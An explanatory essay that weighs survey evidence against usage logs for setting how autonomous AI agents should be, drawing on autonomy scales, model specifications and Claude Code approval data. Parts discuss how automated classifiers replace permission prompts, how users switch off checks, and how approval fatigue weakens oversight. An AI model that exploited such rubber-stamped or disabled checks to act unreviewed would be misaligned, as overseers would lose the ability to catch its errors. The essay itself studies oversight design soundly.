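# Stated or revealed preferences as the basis for specifying how autonomous AI should be

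## What has to be decided, and the kinds of preference that could decide it

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions on a person's behalf, such as editing files, booking flights, sending messages or moving money. Some agents ask the person before every step, and others work alone for hours. An agent's *AI autonomy* is how much it does without a person deciding or approving each step, and somebody has to choose that level. Users' wishes seem the natural guide, but the evidence about them conflicts. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that around eight in ten respondents to a global survey prefer AI that asks before acting in high-stakes matters such as handling money. Yet Anthropic, which develops the programming agent Claude Code, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that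 users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts, which are requests for approval before one specific action.

The two findings can both be true, because the survey asked about high stakes, whereas Anthropic thinks most of its prompts cover safe, routine commands, and the respondents and the programmers are different people. But anyone who builds an agent must decide how often it will stop and ask, and the two findings support opposite choices.

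### Who sets AI autonomy, and where

Product defaults, model specifications and laws all set limits on what an agent may do unasked, and different people write each of them.

A default is the setting that applies unless the user changes it, and the company that sells the product chooses it. On August 14, 2026, for example, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans in "auto mode", in which an automated classifier reviews each action instead of the user. The classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the user. An organisation's administrator can pin a different default for all its staff or turn auto mode off, and an individual user can change modes with a keystroke.

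A model specification is a developer's written account of how its models should behave, which the developer uses in training and evaluation. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Its lead authors are Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and the credits in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) include several Claude models. At OpenAI, any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from many departments approves the final wording (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Some changes came from outside the company through a collective input process, an organised way of turning the views of many members of the public into guidance for a developer or regulator. This process led to several improvements in September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

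The same September update added a rule about AI autonomy. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the assistant and the user must share an understanding of which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must pause for approval. The rule is at the "root" level, so developers and users cannot override it, though they do set the scope. OpenAI also warns against a scope so narrow that the user must confirm trivial actions, because this could teach people to confirm everything automatically. The decline in attention from answering many permission prompts is usually called *approval fatigue*. OpenAI has since reorganised the whole document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and announced the change on October 29, 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz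 compared the versions line by line and found the new one similar to the old in philosophy and in practice (Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

A specification and a default can overlap. OpenAI says its specification covers the model and leaves out much of the product around it. The product often fills in what the specification leaves open. In one of the specification's examples, a user has switched on an "auto-apply code" option and asks for a bug fix. The correct behaviour is to change the code at once, because the setting has already established the scope.

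Legislatures make laws, and regulators and courts supply the detail. A law can require that a person be able to intervene, or forbid companies to leave some kinds of decision to a machine, and neither the developer nor the user can opt out. Lawmakers need categories they can define, which is one reason to use a scale of autonomy. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) gives the levels of driving automation in SAE J3016, an engineering standard for vehicles, as an example of how a scale can provide a basis for both regulation and industry practice.

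### A scale of AI autonomy

Researchers have graded automation for decades, starting with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the role left to the user. Here is that scale applied to an electricity bill that arrives by email (the paper's running example is a research report).

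| Level | User's role | Paying the bill | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user opens the bill, decides to pay it and logs in to the bank. The agent fills in the account number when asked. | The whole process |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan. The user edits it, checks the meter reading personally and leaves the payment form to the agent. | Shared planning, and the power to take over at any point |
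| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the task. It asks whether the household would rather pay now or in instalments, then arranges the payment to suit. | Advice, preferences, requests for changes, a pause |
| 4 | Approver | The agent checks the amount and picks the account and the date. It asks for a yes or no before the money leaves. | Approval of consequential actions, and help when the agent gets stuck |
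| 5 | Observer | The agent pays the bill. | An activity log and an emergency off-switch |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent asks the user something at both. At level 3 the user is a consultant, whose answers to open questions shape the decision, while at level 4 the user is an approver, who can only accept or reject a decision already made. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of level 4, along with getting an agent to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

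An agent that "asks before acting" could sit anywhere from level 1 to level 4, so a survey majority in favour of asking does not determine which level people want. One agent can also operate at different levels for different tasks. A household might let its agent pay any bill under £50 without asking but require approval for the rest. Auto mode in Claude Code does not fit the scale well, because a classifier does most of the reviewing that the scale assigns to the user. For the user, it is close to level 4 with few approvals left to give.

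The scale is useful here because Feng and colleagues treat AI autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. They define it as the extent to which an agent's designers mean it to operate without user involvement, and they keep the model, the tools and the request the same at all five levels of their example. Designers can make a very capable agent stop for approval at every step, or let a program that can only use a calculator run unsupervised all day. If capability alone determined AI autonomy, there would be nothing to decide by preference. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, makes the same separation and concludes that a benchmark score does not show how much involvement an agent needs from its user.

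Other scales link autonomy more closely to capability. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, in a 2023 scale that *Defining AI Agents* also covers, tie higher levels of AI autonomy to progress in general capability. The label "consultant" can also cause confusion, because it refers to the AI in their scale but to the user in Feng and colleagues' scale.

Feng and colleagues also propose using the scale for governance. An outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit, would issue an "autonomy certificate" specifying the highest level at which a given agent may operate. A change to the agent's tools or environment would require a renewal.

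### Stated, revealed and idealised preferences

A *stated preference* is what people say they want, in a survey, an interview, a written instruction or a deliberation. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from people's choices. The AI Safety Book's *Preferences* defines *idealised preferences* as the ones a person would hold with perfect information and judgment.

A shopper says she wants to check her supermarket receipt before she leaves the shop, but every week she pockets it unread. Her stated preference is to check it, and her revealed preference, on the simplest reading, is not to bother. Her idealised preference is what she would want with full information, and it depends on how often and by how much the till overcharges her, which she does not know. If it overcharges her by a few pence once in a thousand visits, she would probably go on pocketing the receipt and stop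 feeling guilty about it, but if it overcharges her one week in ten, she would start to read it. Idealised preferences can therefore match either what a person says or what she does, and in this case nobody can know which without finding out about the till's errors.

Nobody has perfect information, so a more modest standard is often more useful. *Reflective endorsement* is the approval a person would give to a choice or habit after informed, unhurried thought. Askell and colleagues apply it to *reliance*, which means acting on an AI system's output, or letting the system act, without doing or checking the work oneself. They accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as when someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. *Overreliance* is continuing to rely on the system when it is wrong and the person could have caught the error. For example, approving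 the electricity payment unread is reliance, but it becomes overreliance if the agent has added a zero that the person would have noticed at a glance.

Researchers have long asked which kind of preference should guide an AI system. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel grants that revealed preferences have practical advantages, because an AI system can observe behaviour and welfare economists have studied the approach thoroughly. But he doubts that these preferences carry authority. Behaviour is informative only about choices people actually face, and people adapt their preferences to their circumstances, so satisfying those preferences may not give them what they want or deserve. Even so, most AI systems in wide use rest on the assumption that following human preferences amounts to following human values, according to the IEAI (2026), an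 AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich.

Agents add a complication because they help form the preferences that their developers then measure. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct their preferences partly through interaction with AI systems, and that it is unclear which layer of preference should be authoritative. With AI autonomy, a product that prompts for every trivial command trains its users to click "yes", and the clicks then look like evidence that they never wanted the prompts.

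### AI autonomy and personal autonomy

Developers use the word "autonomy" in two senses, sometimes in the same document. OpenAI says in its overview that it aims to maximise "users' autonomy", but a few pages later "scope of autonomy" refers to the assistant's autonomy. Users have *personal autonomy*, the ability to run their own lives by their own values. Askell and colleagues mean this sense when they ask Claude to respect the user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview".

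Giving an AI agent more autonomy does not necessarily reduce its user's personal autonomy. A person who doesn't care about paperwork may run her own life better if she hands all her bills to a level 4 agent. She would lose personal autonomy if the agent began to decide things that matter to her, such as which charities to support, without her noticing. An agent that required her approval for every payment, against her considered wishes, would also intrude. That would be *paternalism*, which means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. Low AI autonomy therefore doesn't guarantee respect for the user, and a developer who overrides people's choices in the name of keeping them in control owes them a justification.

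### Three questions about control

Arguments about whether people "want control over AI" often run together three questions:

- How much control does a person want over their own agent?
- How much control does that person want other people to keep over theirs?
- How much control should society keep over AI?

Someone can give three different answers without inconsistency. A tenant may let her own agent pay the rent unasked and still want her landlord to read every eviction notice before the landlord's agent sends it. She wants this because the notices affect her, which is not a paternalistic reason. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) holds that there must be limits on what users can get AI systems to do to other people. It notes that several writers have drawn those limits from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, on which, roughly, people may use AI as they wish so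 long as they do not use it to harm others. If the tenant also wanted her landlord to keep control for the landlord's own sake, that reason would be paternalistic and would need a separate defence.

Society's control concerns whether people, through governments, developers or other institutions, can inspect, correct and stop AI systems. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI, but add that supporting oversight does not mean doing whatever individual users say. A user who lets an agent work freely in a folder of code has not expressed a preference about whether anyone should be able to shut the model down.

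How people use their own agents is direct evidence only of how autonomous they want those agents to be. When a programmer approves nearly every prompt, that is evidence of how much the prompts are worth to that programmer, in that product, on that kind of task. The approvals can also bear indirectly on what rules should apply to everyone. If people cannot stay attentive through a long run of prompts, a law that depends on their attention will protect nobody, however many voters want it. But this is evidence about what works, not about what people want for their neighbours or their society.

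Survey answers have a different weakness. They can address any of the three questions, and the wording may not settle which one. A respondent who says AI should ask before it suggests a medical action might be picturing her own phone, or a hospital's system deciding about her father. This ambiguity alone could explain some of the gap between the eight in ten and the 97%, even if no one was inconsistent.

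Product defaults mix the questions again. Each user needs to think only about their own agent, but the company sets one default for all users, including newcomers who have never seen a permission prompt, and that default also affects people who don't use the product. A company that bases the default on its current users' clicks is using their choices about their own agents to decide how much control everyone else will start with.

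## Asking people how much control they want

Researchers' questions about control over AI range from how people feel about AI in daily life to whether an agent should confirm an appointment by itself. Large majorities say they want more control when the question is general, but answers to specific questions depend on the task, what could go wrong and which alternatives the researchers offer.

### Control over AI in general

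For *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults between June 9 and 15, 2025, to choose between two statements about control over AI. Most (61%) chose "I'd like more control over how AI is used in my life", while 17% were comfortable with the control they had and 21% were not sure. In August 2024, 55% wanted more control.

One respondent who wants "more control" may want to switch off the AI summaries in her search results, while another may want a bank manager to read his loan application. The same survey suggests that many respondents were thinking about other people's use of AI. About 57% felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and the same share would feel more negative about applying for a loan if an AI program made the decision. Neither answer concerns an agent that the respondent has chosen to use.

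The answers about personal help were milder. Asked how much they would let AI "assist you with your day-to-day tasks and activities", 13% said a lot, 60% a little and 27% not at all. 54% thought AI would never reach a point where they would trust it to make important decisions, down from 63% a year earlier, and most of the change went to "not sure". A single score for "caution about AI" would hide the fact that more Americans came to want control over this period while fewer ruled out ever giving it up.

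Opinions also varied by field. When Pew Research Center asked what role AI should play in different areas, 73% of respondents said it should have no role in advising people about their faith in God, 60% said the same about governing the country, and only 12% said so about weather forecasting.

Surveys from 2026 show that Americans are using AI more while remaining worried about it. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults conducted between June 22 and 28, 52% felt more concerned than excited about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", and 9% felt more excited than concerned. The concerned share has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023. But the share of Americans who think they interact with AI several times a day or more rose from 22% in February 2024 to 36% in February 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). For *Americans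 and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. They found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 on a slightly different question, and that 24% use them daily. They also found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. People can evidently worry about AI and still use more of it, so measuring their worry does not help a developer decide when an agent should stop and ask.

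### Control over agents and particular tasks

The finding that eight in ten people prefer agents that ask first comes from the sixth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues surveys, which covered more than a thousand people in many countries and fed into a deliberative forum on agents. The high-stakes matters included handling money, medical suggestions and family logistics, and respondents wanted to be asked "even when that means slower performance". Mentioning slower performance makes this more informative than a question about control in general. But the project's summary does not give the exact wording or the length of the delay, and people who would accept ten seconds might refuse an hour.

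The wish for human help was even stronger. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94% want a person to step in when the AI makes an error. Three-quarters consider automatic refunds for AI-caused financial mistakes very important. Both wishes are about what happens after a mistake, so an agent at level 5 of Feng and colleagues' scale, which acts without asking, could satisfy them if the company behind it answered complaints quickly and paid refunds.

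The polling company YouGov asked Americans what they would let AI do "without any human review or oversight". Of those polled, 65% definitely would not let it fly a passenger plane they were on, and 55% definitely would not let it decide whether they got a job. They were most open to AI negotiating the price of a major purchase or answering their calls and messages, but only 28% would definitely or probably allow either. The question covered only AI acting without oversight, so people who refused might still accept an agent that drafts every reply and waits for their approval before sending it.

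When pollsters do offer options in between, many people choose them. The research company Censuswide surveyed 2,000 adults in Britain, and InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026) reports that 84% are not ready to give agents significant control. That 84% is made up of the 34% of respondents who would give agents no control, the 27% who would most like an agent to prepare an action and wait for approval, and the 23% who would let it do routine tasks alone and ask about the important ones. No single default would suit the whole group, because some want no agent at all and others would let one do routine work without asking.

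In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults with experience of AI about 45 everyday tasks in nine domains. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each domain between April and July 2026, which produced 2,601 ratings. Respondents imagined that an AI system could do the task completely and then answered "how much of the task would you want it to do?" on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), where 2 means "a moderate amount".

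| Domain | One of its five tasks | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | Practising a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Adjusting heating and lighting | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Workplace | Reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | Keeping track of medication | 1.95 |
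| Creative work | Drafting stories and articles | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | Writing a journal | 1.51 |

The order of the domains is unsurprising, but the highest and lowest averages are less than one step apart. People differ from each other by much more. In personal finance, 17.0% of answers gave the AI the entire task and 18.7% gave it none, so a default based on the average of 2.07 would give the AI too little or too much of the task for more than a third of respondents. The survey has too few ratings to rank individual tasks, with fewer than 60 per task on average.

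Wheeler and colleagues also found that trust in the agent for the specific task was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. One extra point of trust was associated with wanting about half a point more automation. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they feared that life would become less fulfilling. General attitude to AI did not clearly predict the automation people wanted once the model included these factors. It may still have an indirect effect, because people who like AI probably trust it with more tasks. Even so, the result is another reason not to base defaults on the public's general attitude to AI.

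Respondents who wanted the AI to do at least part of a task then described in their own words how it should do it. Wheeler and colleagues found a preference for what they call *bounded autonomy*, in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps the important decisions. One respondent wanted an agent to work "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Another wanted it to find a time for an appointment but ask before confirming. Both descriptions fit level 4, where the user approves consequential actions. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66% described the AI as a helper, 48% asked it to carry out the task, and about a quarter did both.

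However, only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override, whereas eight in ten people in the Global Dialogues chose permission-seeking agents. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, since the Global Dialogues asked about high-stakes tasks and Wheeler and colleagues included recipes and packing lists. The form of the question probably matters too. Few people think to mention approval unprompted, and someone who asks an AI to "help" may assume they have the final say. The 8.8% therefore likely understates how many people want that right, while the eight in ten figure shows what people choose when offered the option.

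The respondents were also unusually positive about AI. About 62% had a positive attitude to it and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, so the general public might well give lower scores.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Yijia Shao and colleagues, 2025) examined 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with an agent, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary. The experts were judging what the technology requires, while the workers were saying what they wanted, so the gap does not show that the workers were wrong. A payroll clerk may agree that an agent could run the payroll alone and still want to check it, because her colleagues will come to her if their pay is short.

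### From advice to action

People also want different kinds of advice from AI systems and human experts. In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov presented four styles of adviser in scenarios about health and finance. Participants consistently rejected the styles that restricted their choice. They wanted information and a recommendation from a human expert, but only information from an AI.

That preference may depend on what people imagine an AI adviser to be like. The blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI* quotes Wiesenfeld and Nov, who cite research in which people were more likely to follow a human's advice than an AI's, but the difference nearly vanished when the AI seemed human-like. They also point out that many people keep using agents that make decisions for them, despite the preference Wiesenfeld and Nov's own participants expressed.

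People who take an AI's advice will not necessarily let it act. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants formed impressions of several AI advisers and then considered them for new tasks. They opted out more often when the role gave the AI more autonomy. A survey about advice may therefore overstate how much people would let an AI do.

Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, asked people about delegation just after showing them answers presented as an AI's work. The 56 participants, nearly all engineering and computer science students at a university in Milan, each watched seven short videos of everyday activities. After each one they answered a question about the order of events, inspected the system's answer and rated their trust in it from 0 to 4. Then they chose what they would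 do with a similar task in future:

- In 58.7% of the 392 trials they would use the AI but check its output independently.
- In 29.1% they would reject its help.
- In 12.2% they would delegate fully.

Trust made participants more willing to delegate, but they often still chose to check. In 79% of the trials with a trust rating of 3 or 4, they chose to check or reject. Even at the maximum rating, they chose to check in 37 trials and to delegate fully in 27. Developers therefore can't assume that people who trust an agent have given it permission to act alone.

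The participants were choosing a policy for an imagined task, though, so they never had to spend time on the checking they promised. "Checking" could also mean anything from a glance at one scene to working out the whole answer again. The 58.7% is best read as the share of cases in which people would like a check to happen.

Participants' answers also shifted during the roughly fifteen-minute session. With each successive video, the odds of a participant choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22%, although trust showed no such trend. Chiatti and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory and cannot tell whether people were growing familiar with the system or getting tired. The difference matters for setting a default, because familiarity might justify fewer requests, but if people were tired, they would be giving up checks they still wanted.

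### What the answers leave out

Most of these questions leave out the time each interruption takes. If an agent asks for approval forty times a day and each request takes fifteen seconds to read and answer, the person spends ten minutes a day on approvals, plus the time it takes to return to what they were doing. A respondent who pictures a single request before a large payment can give a sensible answer about that payment, but the answer is weak evidence of what they would want for the other thirty-nine requests.

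Most respondents also lack experience of what they are judging. The Collective Intelligence Project found that almost none of the people it surveyed were handing financial tasks to AI yet, so nearly everyone who said that an agent should ask before moving money was imagining the situation. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness, and note that preferences may change once people encounter real errors, benefits and interruptions. They also found that people who have used AI for a task want more of that task automated, which could mean that experience changes preferences or that people who like automation try it first.

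People may also want control that they will rarely exercise. A bank customer may want to be able to cancel any payment within a day, yet use that power once in five years. This is consistent, because she values being able to step in if something goes wrong. A spending limit, an activity log or an undo button gives her control that she can leave alone until she needs it, unlike a permission prompt, which she must answer every time.

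If a survey asks this customer whether she wants control over her agent's payments, she will say yes, but she may mean that she wants the undo button. In that case, a designer would be wrong to read her answer as a request for prompts, and also wrong to take her habit of approving everything as proof that she didn't mean it. The Global Dialogues findings are consistent with this possibility, since respondents wanted agents that make mistakes easy to undo as well as agents that ask for consent.

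### What people will pay to keep a decision

Survey respondents can say they want control at no cost to themselves, so economists have made people pay for it in experiments. The basic method is to let a person choose between making a decision and having somebody else make it, then raise the cost of keeping the decision until the person gives it up. People may keep a decision simply because they expect to do better that way, so the researchers have to separate confidence from the wish for control.

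In *The Control Premium* (2014), David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler measured how much people would give up for control. Participants chose whether a payment should depend on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer. They also estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Based on those estimates, participants would have maximized their expected earnings by choosing their own answer in 56% of the choices, but they did so in 65%. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to control the payment. Overconfidence cannot explain the gap because the comparison uses people's own beliefs.

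Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz used a different design in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). Participants could make a decision about a project or delegate it to another participant, and they stated the least effort from the other person that would make them willing to delegate. At that level of effort, keeping the decision and delegating it should have been equally attractive. Participants later valued the possible payoffs from each option as plain lotteries, with no decision attached. On average, they valued the delegation lottery about 17% more highly than the control lottery. They had therefore required a better lottery to give up the decision, which suggests that they valued deciding for its own sake.

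These experiments show that people can want control even when they have to pay for it, so survey answers about control deserve some weight. But the premiums participants paid do not transfer directly to AI agents. The other party was a person, and people may feel differently about depending on software. The participants also paid money for a limited number of choices in a laboratory, whereas controlling an agent takes the user's attention repeatedly for months.

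Whether a user wants a prompt would also depend on the amount at stake, even if her taste for control stayed the same. Suppose, for illustration, that she would give up 10% of that amount to keep a decision. Approving a £60 electricity bill would then be worth £6 to her, easily enough to justify fifteen seconds of reading. Approving a 20p charge would be worth 2p, and she would probably rather have the fifteen seconds.

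In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people played a negotiation game with help from AI. Welfare was highest when the AI negotiated as the person's delegate. But when asked which mode they would use if they played again, 107 participants chose the adviser, 47 the delegate and 37 a coach. Because they had just played the game, their answers are more informative than answers about an imagined product. However, many of those who chose the adviser gave its effectiveness as a reason, so they may not have realised that they were giving anything up. The question also had no money attached, so it did not measure how much they would pay for control.

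Wheeler and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for an automated version of a task. The median answer was $5 a month, and about 30% of answers were zero. One person offered $200,000 for a one-time service, which shows that hypothetical prices can be unreliable. The survey did not ask how much more or less people would pay for a version that stops and asks. A designer would need that figure to decide whether to include prompts.

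### Questions that can guide a default

A question that can guide a default has to describe the choice that the developer actually faces. For an agent that pays household bills, it might look like this:

*Your agent can pay your household bills. If it asks you each time, you will get about twelve requests a month, and each will take about twenty seconds. If it does not ask, about one payment in 500 will be wrong, and your bank will refund it within a week. Should the agent ask every time, ask only above an amount that you choose, or pay and send you a list afterwards?*

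This wording makes clear whose agent it is and what it will do, so nobody answers with a hospital's or an employer's agent in mind. It also states the downsides of the agent asking first and of it not asking. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) used a similar principle in three experiments with 841 participants, who compared algorithms with human decision-makers while weighing control over a decision against better outcomes. The bill question also offers a middle option, which the British survey suggests many people would take. It separates doing the work from having the final say, since all three answers let the agent do all the work of paying and differ only in when the user has to approve it.

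The numbers have to be true, so the developer must measure the agent's error rate and the time people spend on requests before asking anyone. Researchers can also vary the numbers at random, telling some respondents that one payment in 50 goes wrong and others one in 5,000. The error rate at which most people switch from "ask every time" to another answer shows how much they value being asked, without anyone having to invent a price.

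Researchers should report the full range of answers, because an average would hide a split like the one Wheeler and colleagues found in personal finance. If a fifth of people want to be asked every time and a fifth never want to be asked, the developer needs both a sensible default and a setting that is easy to find. The sample should include people who have never used an agent, since they will start with whatever default the company picks. Where the agent's actions affect other people, such as tenants or job applicants, researchers should ask those people a separate question.

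Finally, the same people should answer again after using the product for a few weeks. Some will have changed their minds because the agent has proved reliable, and others because they are tired of its requests. To tell the two groups apart, the developer can add a harmless wrong payment to a test account and see who notices.

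## Observing how much people rely on AI

Companies that make AI agents can log every request for approval, every answer and every interruption. These logs are the main evidence about reliance in everyday use, but they are indirect. The log entry for an approval is the same whether the user studied the request for a minute or pressed Enter without reading it, so researchers have to guess how carefully users read the requests they approved.

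The fullest records of how much people rely on AI agents come from coding, because programmers were the first to use agents in large numbers. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent activity on Anthropic's public API, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). For most other work, the best evidence comes from older automation, such as driver-assistance systems and hospital software.

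### Approving commands

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is calculated per prompt, so a programmer who answers two hundred a day affects it far more than one who answers five. It also excludes actions that didn't trigger a prompt. An earlier figure, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93%. Rejections therefore fell from 7% of prompts to 3%, but the percentages alone don't show whether users became less careful, the agent proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of users and tasks changed.

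Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run certain shell commands without asking. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer, which can do anything from listing files to deleting them. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts a general-purpose tool such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case nearly half have a broad rule, or only of those with a rule, in which case about a quarter of active users do.

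A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off altogether. OpenAI has seen similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a "sizable minority" of internal users who let Codex, the company's coding agent, run any command that begins with "python", but gives no percentage.

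Someone who is tired of approving one Python script may allow all Python commands because that is the quickest way to stop the prompts, so a changed setting isn't necessarily stronger evidence than a click, even though the user went out of their way to change it. The figure for sessions without checks also combines agents on isolated test machines, where they can do little damage, with agents on laptops that hold company passwords. A programmer could sensibly switch off the checks on the test machine and keep them on the laptop.

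Surveys can fill in some of what the logs miss, though they depend on people describing their own habits accurately. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how often they approve seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or to outside tools. Developers therefore seem to review some obviously risky actions more closely.

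The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers, and the survey can't establish what caused the difference, but it doesn't support the idea that people who understand the risks will read the prompts.

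People may also review only part of an agent's work carefully. Among developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review. The figure for everyone else was 67%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A developer may read every line of a finished program and never notice that the agent opened a file of passwords while writing it.

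Records of approvals may not even show whether a person made the decision. Adam Manji, the technical lead of a London start-up, studied his own company's records in *Who Approved This?* (2026). The company required someone other than the author to approve each change to its main code. Over about three weeks, Manji's account approved 86 changes, and AI agents submitted all of those approvals. He had made some of the decisions himself and left others to the agents, but he kept no record of which were which. Counting approvals by account would therefore credit him with 86 decisions, when the true number is unknown. These were approvals of finished code rather than permission prompts, and records from one small company can't show how common the practice is.

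### Rejecting plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans. They reject plans thirteen times as often as they reject individual commands.

The difference matters because people who had stopped caring what the agent does would presumably approve its plans without scrutiny too. Users still exercise control when a decision seems worth making. A plan to rebuild a shop's checkout page determines the agent's next hour of work, so approving it has far more effect than giving permission to list the files in a folder.

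Other records support this reading. For *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Stanford collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had chosen to publish their logs. When users interrupted an agent, it had just presented a finished plan in 14.7% of cases, although such presentations made up only 0.1% of all the agents' actions. Many users evidently wait for the plan and then redirect the agent before it changes any code.

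Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different method. A classifier attributed each significant decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, such as which files to change and which commands to run. The percentages are estimates because an AI model did the classifying, and a user who lets a decision pass may have agreed with it or never noticed it.

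Users who reject a plan may also still want the work done. A reply like "use the existing database instead" corrects the plan, and the 39% includes both corrections and outright refusals. Plans are easier to judge than commands, because the agent writes them in ordinary language while a command may be a cryptic line of code. Some users may approve commands because the commands don't matter, and others because they can't tell which ones do. It would be worrying if users couldn't tell, since a harmless plan can include a harmful command, and most testers in an Anthropic experiment approved a plainly dangerous one.

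Plan rejections therefore show that many users want to decide what an agent sets out to do, but not that they would let it use any means to do it.

### What changes with experience

People's habits change as they use an agent more. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

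These two trends are compatible. Someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt the agent, because they can reject its next action instead, while someone who has turned off approval prompts has to interrupt it as it works. Anthropic interprets the change as a move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary.

That interpretation is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. The share of turns interrupted, 9%, doesn't measure how closely people watched the other 91%. Many interruptions have little to do with oversight. In a sample of 500,000, 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because people already had enough help to carry on alone.

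The most experienced users in the study were also unusually heavy users. The automatic-approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before that point. The rise in automatic approval from 20% to over 40% could reflect individuals changing their habits, cautious people leaving, or both. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may have wanted automatic approval but not found the setting.

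Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions is consistent with the agent needing less correction. These figures don't contradict those for customers, because they count interventions per session rather than per turn, and Anthropic's employees know the product unusually well. But they show that a company could report human involvement as rising or falling, depending on whom it studied and what it counted.

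Baumann and colleagues counted objections more broadly. Users in their data interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, but after about 46% of turns they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something had failed. These users were clearly paying attention to the results. However, they had agreed to publish their sessions, and the data leave out some abandoned sessions, so the true rate of dissatisfaction may differ.

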